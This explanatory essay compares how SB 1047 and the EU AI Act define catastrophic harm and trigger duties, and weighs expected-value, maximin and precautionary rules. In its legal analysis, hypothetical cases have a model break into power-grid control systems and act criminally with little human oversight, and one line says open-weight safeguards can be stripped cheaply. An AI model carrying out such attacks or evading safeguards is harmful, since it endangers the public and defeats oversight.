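# Catastrophic-harm thresholds in California's SB 1047 and the EU AI Act

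## The two laws and the terms they use

SB 1047 and the EU AI Act, both from 2024, deal among other things with the possibility that a very capable AI model contributes to a disaster. SB 1047 was a California bill that the state legislature passed but the governor vetoed, so it never took effect. The AI Act is a European Union regulation that has been in force since 1 August 2024. It covers AI much more widely than SB 1047 did, from chatbots to border control, but one of its chapters deals with roughly the same small group of models as SB 1047. For that group, both laws reserve their heaviest duties for situations where large-scale harm is a concern.

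### SB 1047 in California

The bill's full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, and three other senators (Roth, Rubio and Stern) were coauthors. Tech Policy Press' legislation tracker entry, *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), gives its start date as 7 February 2024. California bills can also have outside "sponsors", organisations that promote a bill and often help to draft it. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, lists three for SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Action California and the youth-led group Encode Justice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers, publicly supported the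 bill.

The State Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024. The Senate passed it the next day, by 29 votes to 9.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), placed most of its duties on developers. Before training a large enough model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a "safety and security protocol" for testing the model and managing its risks. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", the bill's term for the catastrophes it aimed to prevent, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Developers would also have needed a yearly outside audit from 2026, and would have had to report any safety incident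 to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

The bill would also have required companies renting out very large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved yearly updates to the size limits that determined which models the bill covered.

The Attorney General could have sued for penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation that caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model just over the bill's $100 million cost threshold, the maximum penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

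Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to using model size as the test for regulation and asked for a firmer empirical basis. That month he also asked three experts to lead a study of how California should govern frontier AI models, which became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). In 2025 Wiener introduced a less demanding bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed.

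### The EU AI Act

The European Parliament voted for the AI Act on 13 March 2024, as the law firm Sidley recounts in *One Step Closer* (2024). The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it on 21 May 2024, according to its *Voting result* (2024).

Most of the Act regulates AI according to its use. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses, requires disclosure for others (a chatbot must tell users that it is one), and sets no requirements for the rest. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how the EU scrambled in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, to adapt the draft to generative AI. The result was a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks,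 with two levels of duty.

The lower level applies to every provider of such a model. The Act uses "provider" for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content as their obligations. The upper level is for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Their providers must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

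The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025, and enforcement of them begins on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. For models already on the market before 2 August 2025, the Act applies from 2 August 2027, according to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

In the year before enforcement began, providers had to comply but the Commission could not yet penalise them. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it went through providers' risk assessments with them. The office still prefers to start with these dialogues, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had stronger powers, which it sets out in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It can demand information,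 request access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

An amending law, the AI Omnibus, was adopted shortly before that date. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), reports that it was signed on 8 July 2026 and that legislators rushed it through to change the deadlines for high-risk systems, which are now in December 2027 and August 2028. The date when enforcement begins for general-purpose models did not change.

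### Models, computation and weights

The EU AI Act distinguishes an AI *model* from an AI *system*. A model becomes part of a system once someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A chatbot on a website is a system, and the model is the trained part that produces its answers. The Act's systemic-risk rules cover the model, as SB 1047's rules did, so they can apply whatever product a company later builds on it.

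A *general-purpose model* is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that others can build into many kinds of product. This paraphrases the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which excludes models still in research or prototyping. Large models that write text or computer code are the typical case. Since "a wide range" is hard to measure, the Commission's guidelines also count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 operations. American writers more often say "foundation models", and Bommasani and colleagues treat the two terms as equivalent.

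*Frontier models* are the most capable of these. The report by Bommasani and colleagues lists OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 among its examples from March 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) points out that the term has no agreed definition. Some governments define it by a fixed amount of computation, while some critics dismiss it as hype. The companies that signed safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul defined a frontier model relative to other models, as a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced ones.

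Neither law's scope depends on the word "frontier". SB 1047 had it in its title, but its duties applied to a "covered model", which it defined by computation and cost. The AI Act uses the term "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, which is nearly the same as the Seoul test.

*Training computation*, or training compute, is the amount of arithmetic used to make a model. A model consists largely of *weights*, numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training starts with useless weights and repeatedly adjusts them using data, and each adjustment takes many calculations. These calculations are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is roughly a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed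 by 25 zeros), and California's was ten times as much, at 10^26.

FLOP here means a total number of operations. The same abbreviation is also used for speed, in operations per second, and even careful policy writing confuses the two. CSIS, for example, spells it out as "per second" in a passage about training totals. SB 1047 used both measures. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations in total, and it regulated computing clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations *per second*. A cluster of exactly that speed, running at full capacity, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the bill's threshold for models, and a little over one day to reach the EU's. Actual training runs take longer on the same machines because no cluster sustains its theoretical maximum.

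*Fine-tuning* means adjusting a trained model's weights by training it further on additional data, for example to make it better at medical questions. It usually takes far less computation than the original training, so SB 1047 set a lower threshold for it.

A model has *open weights* when its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Other developers keep theirs on their own servers and sell access. The choice matters for safety rules because a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own machines, but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. People who have the weights can also remove the safeguards. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, estimates that doing this to the leading open models of the time took under $2.50 and 45 minutes of work.

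Both laws made allowances for models whose weights are published. SB 1047's shutdown requirement, in its final form, covered only models and copies that the developer still controlled. The AI Act reduces the documentation duties for providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the licence must let others use, change and pass on the model, and the provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. Models with systemic risk do not get the exemption.

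### The four parts of a trigger

A *trigger* here means the set of conditions that must hold before a law's special duties apply. Together, a trigger and the duty it sets off have four parts.

Legislators may describe the harm a law covers in general words or set a *harm threshold*, a minimum severity the harm must reach to count, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money.

Another is the set of models covered. No regulator can examine every model, so laws use a measurable feature to pick out the ones worth attention. This is often the amount of computation used in training, with a *compute threshold* above which a model is covered or presumed dangerous. It could also be training cost or number of users. Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advise governments to be ready to replace the measure as well as the cutoff.

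The *evidence standard* is how likely a harm must be, or how well supported the case for expecting it must be, before a duty applies. It is easy to confuse with the harm threshold, which is how severe the harm must be. The AI Act's definition of risk helps distinguish the two because it combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

Finally, meeting a threshold triggers a duty, which can range from publishing a document to keeping a finished model off the market. One law can contain several duties, each with its own evidence standard. Under SB 1047, a developer had to write a safety protocol if the planned model was large and expensive, but the prohibition on release applied only if the model posed an unreasonable risk.

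The table shows the four parts for both laws. It follows the text the California Legislature passed and, for how a model enters the EU's upper level, the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

| Part | SB 1047 (vetoed) | EU AI Act, systemic-risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Harm named | Critical harm: mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, brought about in listed ways, or other grave harm of comparable severity | Systemic risk: significant impact through a model's reach, or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society; no figures |
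| Models covered | Training above 10^26 operations and $100 million; or fine-tuning of a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and above $10 million | General-purpose models with high-impact capabilities, or that the Commission designates as equivalent |
| Evidence required | For the protocol, only size and cost; for the ban on release, an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Capability on a level with the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
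| Duty that follows | Safety protocol, testing, shutdown capability, audits; no release where the risk is unreasonable | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |

A law can be strict in one of these parts and lenient in another. For example, it might count only the worst harms but require little proof that they are coming. Calling the whole law "precautionary", meaning that it acts against a serious threat before anyone has proven the harm, therefore tells readers little unless they know which part the word describes.

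## Expected-value, worst-case and threshold rules compared

Lawmakers can assess rare disasters by multiplying the size of each possible loss by its probability and comparing the result with the cost of preventing it. They can also consider only the worst possible outcome, or call for governments to act on certain threats before scientists have proven them. Economists and philosophers have turned these approaches into decision rules, mostly in debates about climate change, genetically modified crops and nuclear power. Two hypothetical dangers, A and B, show where the rules differ.

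### Expected value

The expected value of a choice is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the outcomes are losses, the sum is an expected loss.

Danger A is a 1 in 10,000 chance, each year, of losing $50 billion at once. Its expected loss is $50 billion divided by 10,000, or $5 million a year. Danger B is 1,000 separate losses of $100,000 every year, so its expected loss is $100 million a year. Suppose a regulator can eliminate danger A for $20 million a year.

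A regulator who goes by expected value would reject this precaution, since it costs $20 million a year and saves $5 million a year on average. Reducing the risk of B could save more, because its expected loss is twenty times as large. The precaution against A would be worth its cost only if the annual probability were above 1 in 2,500, the point at which the expected loss from a $50 billion harm reaches $20 million. If a single payment of $20 million removed A for good, however, it would pay for itself in four years (ignoring interest), and the regulator should accept.

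US federal agencies have to apply something close to an expected-value rule. According to Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), cost-benefit analysis has been at the core of federal rulemaking since 1981, and a White House office, OIRA, must review the analysis for every significant regulation before approving it. Presidents have told agencies to regulate only if the benefits justify the costs, according to legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* (2005). Those instructions bind federal agencies, while a state legislature can use another test, although American negligence law contains a similar comparison between the burden of a precaution and the harm it would prevent.

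### Maximin

Maximin, short for "maximise the minimum", is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

For danger A, the worst outcome is a loss of $20 million if the regulator buys the precaution and $50 billion if it does nothing, so a regulator who follows maximin buys it. The 1 in 10,000 chance doesn't affect the decision, and the price barely does, since the regulator would still buy at $49 billion a year. Danger B doesn't affect it either, because its $100 million is lost whether or not the regulator deals with A. If the regulator could afford to remove only one of the two dangers, it would remove A.

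Minimax regret, a related rule, also works without probabilities. Regret is the gap between the result someone got and the best result they could have got in the same circumstances. If the regulator buys the precaution and no disaster was coming, the regret is the wasted $20 million. If the regulator does nothing and the disaster comes, the regret is the $50 billion loss minus the $20 million that would have prevented it. The rule is to minimize the largest possible regret, so the regulator again buys the precaution. If the precaution cost more than $25 billion, half the loss, the regulator would not buy it, because wasting the money would then be the greater regret. Under maximin, the regulator would still buy it at any price below $50 billion.

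Scholars disagree about which of the two rules better expresses precaution. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Chisholm and Clarke argued for minimax regret in 1993 because it gives some weight to the benefits that a precaution would sacrifice. Hansson replied in 1997 that taking precautions means avoiding worst cases, and defended maximin.

### A harm threshold applied to the same dangers

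Suppose a law covers only harms of at least $500 million, the figure in SB 1047. Danger A would cause a $50 billion loss, so the law covers it. Danger B causes many smaller losses that total only $100 million a year, so the law leaves it out, even though its average annual loss is twenty times A's.

Once the law covers A, the regulator still needs a rule, such as expected value or maximin, for deciding how much precaution is enough. The threshold does not determine whether anyone should spend $20 million a year to remove A.

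### When nobody knows the probability

The calculation was easy because it used a single probability, 1 in 10,000. If experts can agree only that the yearly chance of A is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100, the expected loss is between $50,000 and $500 million. The $20 million precaution would cost 400 times the expected loss at the low end of that range, but only one twenty-fifth of it at the high end.

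If the regulator takes a midpoint between the two probabilities, the decision depends on which midpoint it uses. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 200, which gives an expected loss of $250 million and a strong case for buying. The geometric mean is 1 in 10,000, which gives the same $5 million as before and a case against buying. The regulator has no evidence for preferring either mean.

Another approach is to assign probabilities to the risk estimates themselves. In the simplest version, one group of experts puts the risk at 1 in a million, another puts it at 1 in 100, and the regulator estimates how likely each group is to be right. The precaution is worth taking if the pessimists have more than about a 4 percent chance of being right. That threshold is useful, but a regulator who could not estimate the risk may be no better at estimating whether that chance is 2 percent or 6 percent.

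The economist Frank Knight distinguished in 1921 between risk, where people can measure the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they cannot. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, uses the term "bounded uncertainty" for cases like danger A, where people know only the limits within which the probability lies. This is almost ordinary risk when the limits are close together and almost pure uncertainty when they are very far apart. A worse condition is ignorance, in which people do not even know what kinds of harm are possible.

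Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, uses the term "deep uncertainty" for probabilities that analysts cannot quantify with reasonable confidence. Farber's examples of unprecedented events include runaway AI and climate tipping points, neither of which has a past record from which to calculate a frequency. Farber warns that analysts who ignore or marginalize such outcomes can seriously distort their results.

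Expected value still helps in some of these cases. Sunstein describes break-even analysis, in which the regulator checks whether a decision would be right throughout the range. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, it should go ahead whatever the probabilities. Likewise, a precaution against danger A is worth taking if it costs less than $50,000 and not if it costs more than $500 million. The method gives no answer for costs in between, such as $20 million.

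Waiting for better information is also sometimes sensible. Until 2023, Circular A-4, the White House's guidance to agencies on cost-benefit analysis, suggested that they consider deferring a decision when the problem was a lack of data, while noting that delay has its own costs. For danger A, each year of delay means another year of exposure to a $50 billion loss of unknown probability.

Some economists deny that there is a problem. Milton Friedman, following the statistician L. J. Savage, thought we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. On that view, a regulator who refuses to pay $20 million has in effect put the chance of A below 1 in 2,500. Sunstein accepts that choices reveal implied probabilities, but not that these are a sound basis for policy, since one could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labrador retrievers make about cars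 and strangers.

He concedes that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation and that officials can usually put some limits on a probability, such as above 1 percent and below 5. AI is one of his harder cases, and he sees no basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from it in the next 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent. Some researchers do, however, build numerical models of particular AI risks.

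### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting on a possible harm before it is proven. Part of the motive comes from past cases such as asbestos, an example the encyclopedia gives. By the time scientists had established the link between asbestos and lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

The philosopher Neil Manson proposed in 2002 that all versions of the precautionary principle share a structure, which *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) sets out. A *damage condition* describes the harmful effect an activity might have. A *knowledge condition* specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm. If both hold, the principle prescribes a *remedy*, which can be anything from more research to a ban. These correspond to the harm named in a legal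 trigger, its evidence standard and the duty that follows.

Filling the three slots differently produces very different rules. The table compares two official formulations with one that Manson constructed to criticise.

| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | Full scientific certainty not necessary | No postponing of cost-effective measures on grounds of uncertainty |
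| Wingspread statement (1998) | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Some links between cause and effect may be unproven | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |
| Manson's "catastrophe principle" | Catastrophe | Bare possibility | The proposed precaution |

The Rio wording makes the weaker demand for action. Turner and Hartzell point out that someone who takes no precautions still complies with it, as long as they do not give scientific uncertainty as their reason. The philosopher Daniel Steel thinks this understates what the wording requires. According to the encyclopedia, he reads it as ruling out any decision method that leads to inaction under uncertainty, which would exclude a cost-benefit analysis that requires numerical probabilities.

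The knowledge condition causes the most trouble. If a mere possibility of harm is enough, almost any activity qualifies, but if solid evidence is required, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain threats it was meant for. Turner and Hartzell doubt that any wording can be both precise and plausible.

The word "precaution" can mean not doing the risky thing, making the harm less likely, making the harm smaller, or arranging in advance to repair the damage. In SB 1047, the ban on release was a precaution of the first kind, the protections against theft and misuse would have made harm less likely, and the shutdown requirement could have limited harm already under way.

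In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the lawyers Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply the principle directly to AI, arguing that states have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from it. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on the probability and rely on general agreement that it is above zero. This is a very weak knowledge condition, close to the one in Manson's catastrophe principle. EU courts, among other bodies, have had to decide how much evidence a precautionary measure needs, and have their own case law on precaution.

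### Conditions for reasoning from the worst case

Few philosophers defend maximin as a rule for every decision. The best-known attempt to limit it is Stephen Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006). Gardiner starts with a choice between one option that leads to either $100 or being shot and another that leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If the chances are unknown, it would be foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50.

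Gardiner took the conditions that make this example convincing from the political philosopher John Rawls, and added a requirement that the threat be realistic. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, maximin is appropriate when:

- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- the people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects could lead to unacceptable outcomes;
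- the outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Danger A with its original probability of 1 in 10,000 fails the first condition, so Gardiner's principle does not apply and cannot conflict with expected value. With the wide range of probabilities, the principle may well apply. A loss of $50 billion is 2,500 times the price of the precaution, and $20 million is not much for a government to give up. If the threat is credible and the loss unacceptable, the regulator should buy the precaution. But if removing A meant giving up a technology worth $40 billion a year, unrestricted maximin would still favour removing it, since $40 billion is less than $50 billion. Gardiner's principle would not, because nobody could claim to care little about $40 billion a year.

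Gardiner thought climate change met the conditions because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage may be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, seemed manageable for the world economy. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a direct reply, disputes that the principle captures common intuitions about such cases. It offers several precautionary practices from navigation as a better match, and rejects ranking precautionary principles from weak to strong.

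Sunstein (2006) reached a similar position starting from cost-benefit analysis. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* defends precautions against worst cases on three grounds: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits come much later, and some probabilities are unknown. Only the third ground goes beyond expected value. The first two are reasons to think that governments will do too little even by the standard of expected value.

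Much the same is true of the conditions in Sunstein (2019), in *Maximin*. There he calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, but finds it attractive in four situations:

- The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
- They are very improbable, but so bad that removing them makes sense even in terms of expected value.
- The probabilities have "fat tails", meaning that very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones.
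- Nobody can assign probabilities.

In the opening pair of situations, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may favour removing the danger. For example, if danger A had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $500 billion loss, the expected loss would be $50 million, and expected value alone would justify spending $20 million to remove it. A law's focus on catastrophes therefore doesn't prove that its drafters rejected expected value.

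For cases of real uncertainty, Sunstein's 2024 essay recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Suppose that, compared with a ban, allowing a technology could bring a gain of $2 billion a year at best and a loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin favours the ban, which Sunstein thinks is hard to defend if society can easily absorb a $10 million loss. His comparison does not require probabilities, but it does require a rough idea of how much worse one outcome is than another, whereas maximin requires only a ranking of outcomes.

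An intermediate rule gives bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring everything else. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (Buchak, 2023) shows how arguments for worst-case rules can support it. Buchak thinks risk aversion is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than aversion to unknown probabilities. As a rough illustration, a regulator who gave the $50 billion loss more than four times its normal weight would buy the precaution against A even if A's probability were known to be 1 in 10,000.

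### Objections and replies

Critics have long complained that maximin is absurdly cautious. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a choice between an option worth 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and one worth 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Economists who attacked Rawls in the 1970s argued more generally that only someone infinitely risk-averse would choose this way.

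Sunstein thinks it is a mistake to call maximin too risk-averse when probabilities are truly unknown, because that criticism assumes a known risk to compare the aversion with. He grants that the criticism has some force when uncertainty is bounded. If everyone agrees that a terrible outcome has a chance between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, strict maximin could still require regulators to eliminate the risk at great cost.

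An obvious way to repair strict versions of the precautionary principle is to make an exception for very small risks of catastrophe. Stefánsson argues in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that without an exception, any increase in catastrophic risk, however tiny, could outweigh any benefit. The paper then offers a proof that two natural kinds of exception each violate a condition that a good rule for choosing between risky policies should meet. The proof does not affect every reading of the principle, but it makes it less likely that a small amendment will fix the strict ones.

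Another objection is that Gardiner's conditions make the rule trivial. If people can remove a possible catastrophe by giving up almost nothing they care about, everyone will agree to do it. In the hard cases, removing it requires a large sacrifice, and the parties tend to disagree about whether the conditions hold. Gardiner called the costs of climate policy manageable. Sunstein answers that following maximin on climate would greatly raise energy prices and probably increase unemployment and poverty, so nobody could say the sacrifice matters little. On AI, he expects that eliminating the worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

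Money spent on preventing one catastrophe is also unavailable for other problems. Sunstein imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other hazards that are merely very bad but up to 90 percent likely. If it followed maximin, the society could spend everything on one catastrophe and have nothing left for the other hazards. Dangers A and B are a mild version of this problem, because a regulator could spend the whole budget on A while B went on costing $100 million every year.

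Precautions can also be dangerous. Manson compares the catastrophe principle to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the mere possibility of eternal punishment outweighs everything else. The standard reply to Pascal is that some other god might punish people for believing out of self-interest. Similarly, if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a precaution, the mere possibility that the precaution leads to catastrophe is enough to forbid it. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) argues more broadly that every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the strong form of the principle is "literally paralyzing".

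Defenders answer that few people hold the principle in that form. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and Gardiner's requires a credible threat, which rules out the invented catastrophes on both sides. The economist Alan Randall adds that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Steel examined cases that critics had called excessive precaution and found that governments had often either not regulated or taken mild, easily reversed steps, such as warning labels on products containing the sweetener saccharin.

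These replies work against Manson's catastrophe principle and Sunstein's paralysis argument. They are weaker when the precaution carries a credible danger of its own, because then both options pass Gardiner's test. Randall accepts that any sound version has to compare the two dangers. Regulators would then need at least a rough idea of how large and how likely each danger is, which takes much of the same work as cost-benefit analysis.

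### Four questions to ask about a statute

The rules differ on a few specific points, and each point can become a question about a law's text.

The rules differ on whether the duty to prevent a danger depends on its probability. Under expected value, halving the probability halves the amount worth spending on prevention, while under maximin it changes nothing. Gardiner's principle requires a credible threat but no particular likelihood.

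A law that imposes one fixed duty on every harm of $500 million or more treats a $500 million loss the same as danger A. If the $500 million loss has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, its expected loss is $50,000, compared with $5 million for danger A. An expected-value rule would therefore justify spending up to a hundred times as much to prevent A.

Precautionary rules differ in whether they weigh what a developer or regulator spends on the precaution itself, such as testing, security staff or audits. The Rio Declaration calls for "cost-effective" measures, whereas a strict ban applies regardless of the expense.

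**Are forgone benefits weighed?** Forgone benefits are the good things people do without because of a precaution. They need a separate question because a law can count the cost of running the precaution and overlook them. Suppose the precaution against A costs $2 million a year to run and delays products worth $18 million a year. If the expected loss from A is $5 million, the precaution is worth buying when only the running cost is counted, but not when forgone benefits bring the total to $20 million.

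| Rule | Depends on probability? | Grows with severity? | Weighs costs of precaution? | Weighs forgone benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Yes, in proportion | Yes, in proportion | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin | No | Yes, up to the full size of the loss | Only if they would make the worst case worse | Only if they would make the worst case worse |
| Gardiner's core principle | Only in that the threat must be credible | The outcome must be unacceptable | They must matter relatively little | They must matter relatively little |
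| A harm threshold alone | Left open | Left open above the line | Left open | Left open |

A harm threshold and maximin both direct attention to disasters, but as the last row shows, a threshold selects which dangers a law covers, while maximin is a rule for how much to do about them.

Three hypothetical statutes could share a threshold, applying only to harms of at least $500 million, and still require different things. The first requires a developer to publish its safety plan. The second requires every precaution that costs less than the expected loss it prevents. The third prohibits release as long as any chance of such a harm remains. A developer responsible for danger A, at 1 in 10,000, could comply with the first statute without reducing the danger, and could decline the $20 million precaution under the second. Only the third statute, which is also the only one that resembles maximin,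 would require the developer to remove the danger or keep the model off the market.

Maximin does not need a threshold either. Someone could use it to choose between a bet that might lose $10 and one that might lose $20.

Legislators can have reasons for a threshold that are unrelated to maximin. They may think that ordinary lawsuits and insurance already deal with losses like those in danger B, or that governments tend to neglect rare disasters, as Sunstein argues. Some may want to rule out the worst outcomes and otherwise do as well as possible on average. Sunstein cites research by Frohlich and Oppenheimer in which most people made a similar choice when asked how to distribute goods, preferring the highest average provided nobody fell below a decent minimum.

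The four questions apply separately to each duty when a statute attaches several duties to the same threshold, as SB 1047 did with its safety protocol and its ban on release.

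## What SB 1047 counted as a critical harm

Most of SB 1047's duties depended on its definition of "critical harm". The California Legislature's final text lists three specific kinds of harm and a fourth, open-ended one. A harm counted only if a covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, "caused or materially enabled" it.

### The four kinds of harm

The list begins with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Creating or using one counts only if it results in mass casualties. A radiological bomb set off in an empty port would not meet this clause if nobody fell ill, even if decontaminating the port cost $3 billion.

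The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties", or whether serious injuries counted as well as deaths, so a court might have had to decide. The later law, SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

The next category is cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The model must either conduct the attack or provide "precise instructions" for it, so general advice about network security would not qualify. Critical infrastructure means assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety in California. Since the clause covers a "series of cyberattacks", a hundred linked attacks each causing $6 million of damage could together reach the threshold.

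The third kind is mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, intervention or supervision. The model's conduct must also be something that, if a human did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Soliciting or aiding such a crime also counts. This excludes ordinary accidents. If a model running a chemical plant caused an explosion through a mistake that a careful human operator could also have made, the explosion would not meet this clause even if it destroyed $1 billion of property.

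The last kind is "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity to the first three. The radiological bomb in the port might count here, but a large fraud probably would not. Suppose a gang uses a model to write convincing messages and steals $2 billion from pensioners. The fraud involves no weapon or attack on infrastructure, and people direct the model throughout. If the size of the loss alone were enough, any $500 million loss would count, and the conditions on cyberattacks and unsupervised conduct would have no purpose. Courts usually avoid reading one part of a law in a way that makes other parts redundant.

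### The model's contribution and the three exclusions

The bill did not define "materially enabled". In *Guide to SB 1047*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) takes it to mean a significant contribution that makes a real difference to the outcome. By that standard, a model that helps an attacker only by correcting the spelling in their emails has not materially enabled the attack.

Three exclusions narrowed the definition further. One excluded harms that resulted from information the model provided, if an ordinary person could reasonably have found the same information from a source other than a covered model. Smaller models counted as such sources, so the exclusion would have grown as small free models became able to answer harder questions. It applied only to information, so it did not protect a developer whose model itself broke into a network.

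The bill also excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the software's ability to cause the harm. For example, harm from a hacking tool would not count if someone used a covered model only to translate the tool's menus.

The remaining exclusion covered harms that did not result from the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model. Nathan Calvin explains its purpose in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. If criminals modify a safe model to make it dangerous, but could have built a dangerous model from scratch just as easily, the original developer has not materially enabled the harm. Because the listed acts include storage, however, a company that let thieves copy poorly guarded weights could still have been responsible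 for the resulting harm.

According to the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges applying this exclusion would often look for a "but-for cause", asking whether the attacker would have managed the same harm without the developer's actions. If two companies release equally capable models, an attacker who used one could have used the other, so on a strict reading neither company is a but-for cause. The public-information exclusion avoids this problem by ruling out other covered models as alternative sources. The exclusion for the developer's own acts has no such wording, so a court would have had to resolve the problem another way.

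### Two invented cases

Suppose a criminal group directs a covered model to break into the control systems of several California power companies. The model finds the weaknesses and carries out the attack. The blackout lasts four days and ruins equipment and stock worth $900 million, but nobody dies.

The attack on the power grid counts as a critical harm because the grid is critical infrastructure, the damage exceeds $500 million, and the model conducted the attack. The public-information exclusion does not apply, because the model did much more than pass on information. The harm also results from one of the developer's acts, since the developer released the model. The developer's best defence would be that the group had the skill to do the same thing without the model.

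Now suppose a man asks the same model how to make a poisonous gas. The model repeats what an encyclopedia and several popular websites already explain, and the man uses the gas to kill 200 people. The case fits the weapons clause because a chemical weapon caused mass casualties. But anyone could have found the information, so the harm is not a critical harm, even though 200 people died and nobody died in the blackout.

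The result would change if the information were harder to find. Calvin gives the example of a model that does an expert's work by combining obscure virology papers into a way to make and release a bioweapon. The harm would count even if each paper were public, because an ordinary person could not have put them together.

### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

The definition changed substantially during 2024. In the 20 March version, the main term was "hazardous capability". *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a 2 April hearing, describes this as a model's capability to enable one of the listed harms "in a way that would be significantly more difficult" without a covered model. Developers who could reasonably exclude such a capability could make a "positive safety determination", which released them from most of the bill's duties.

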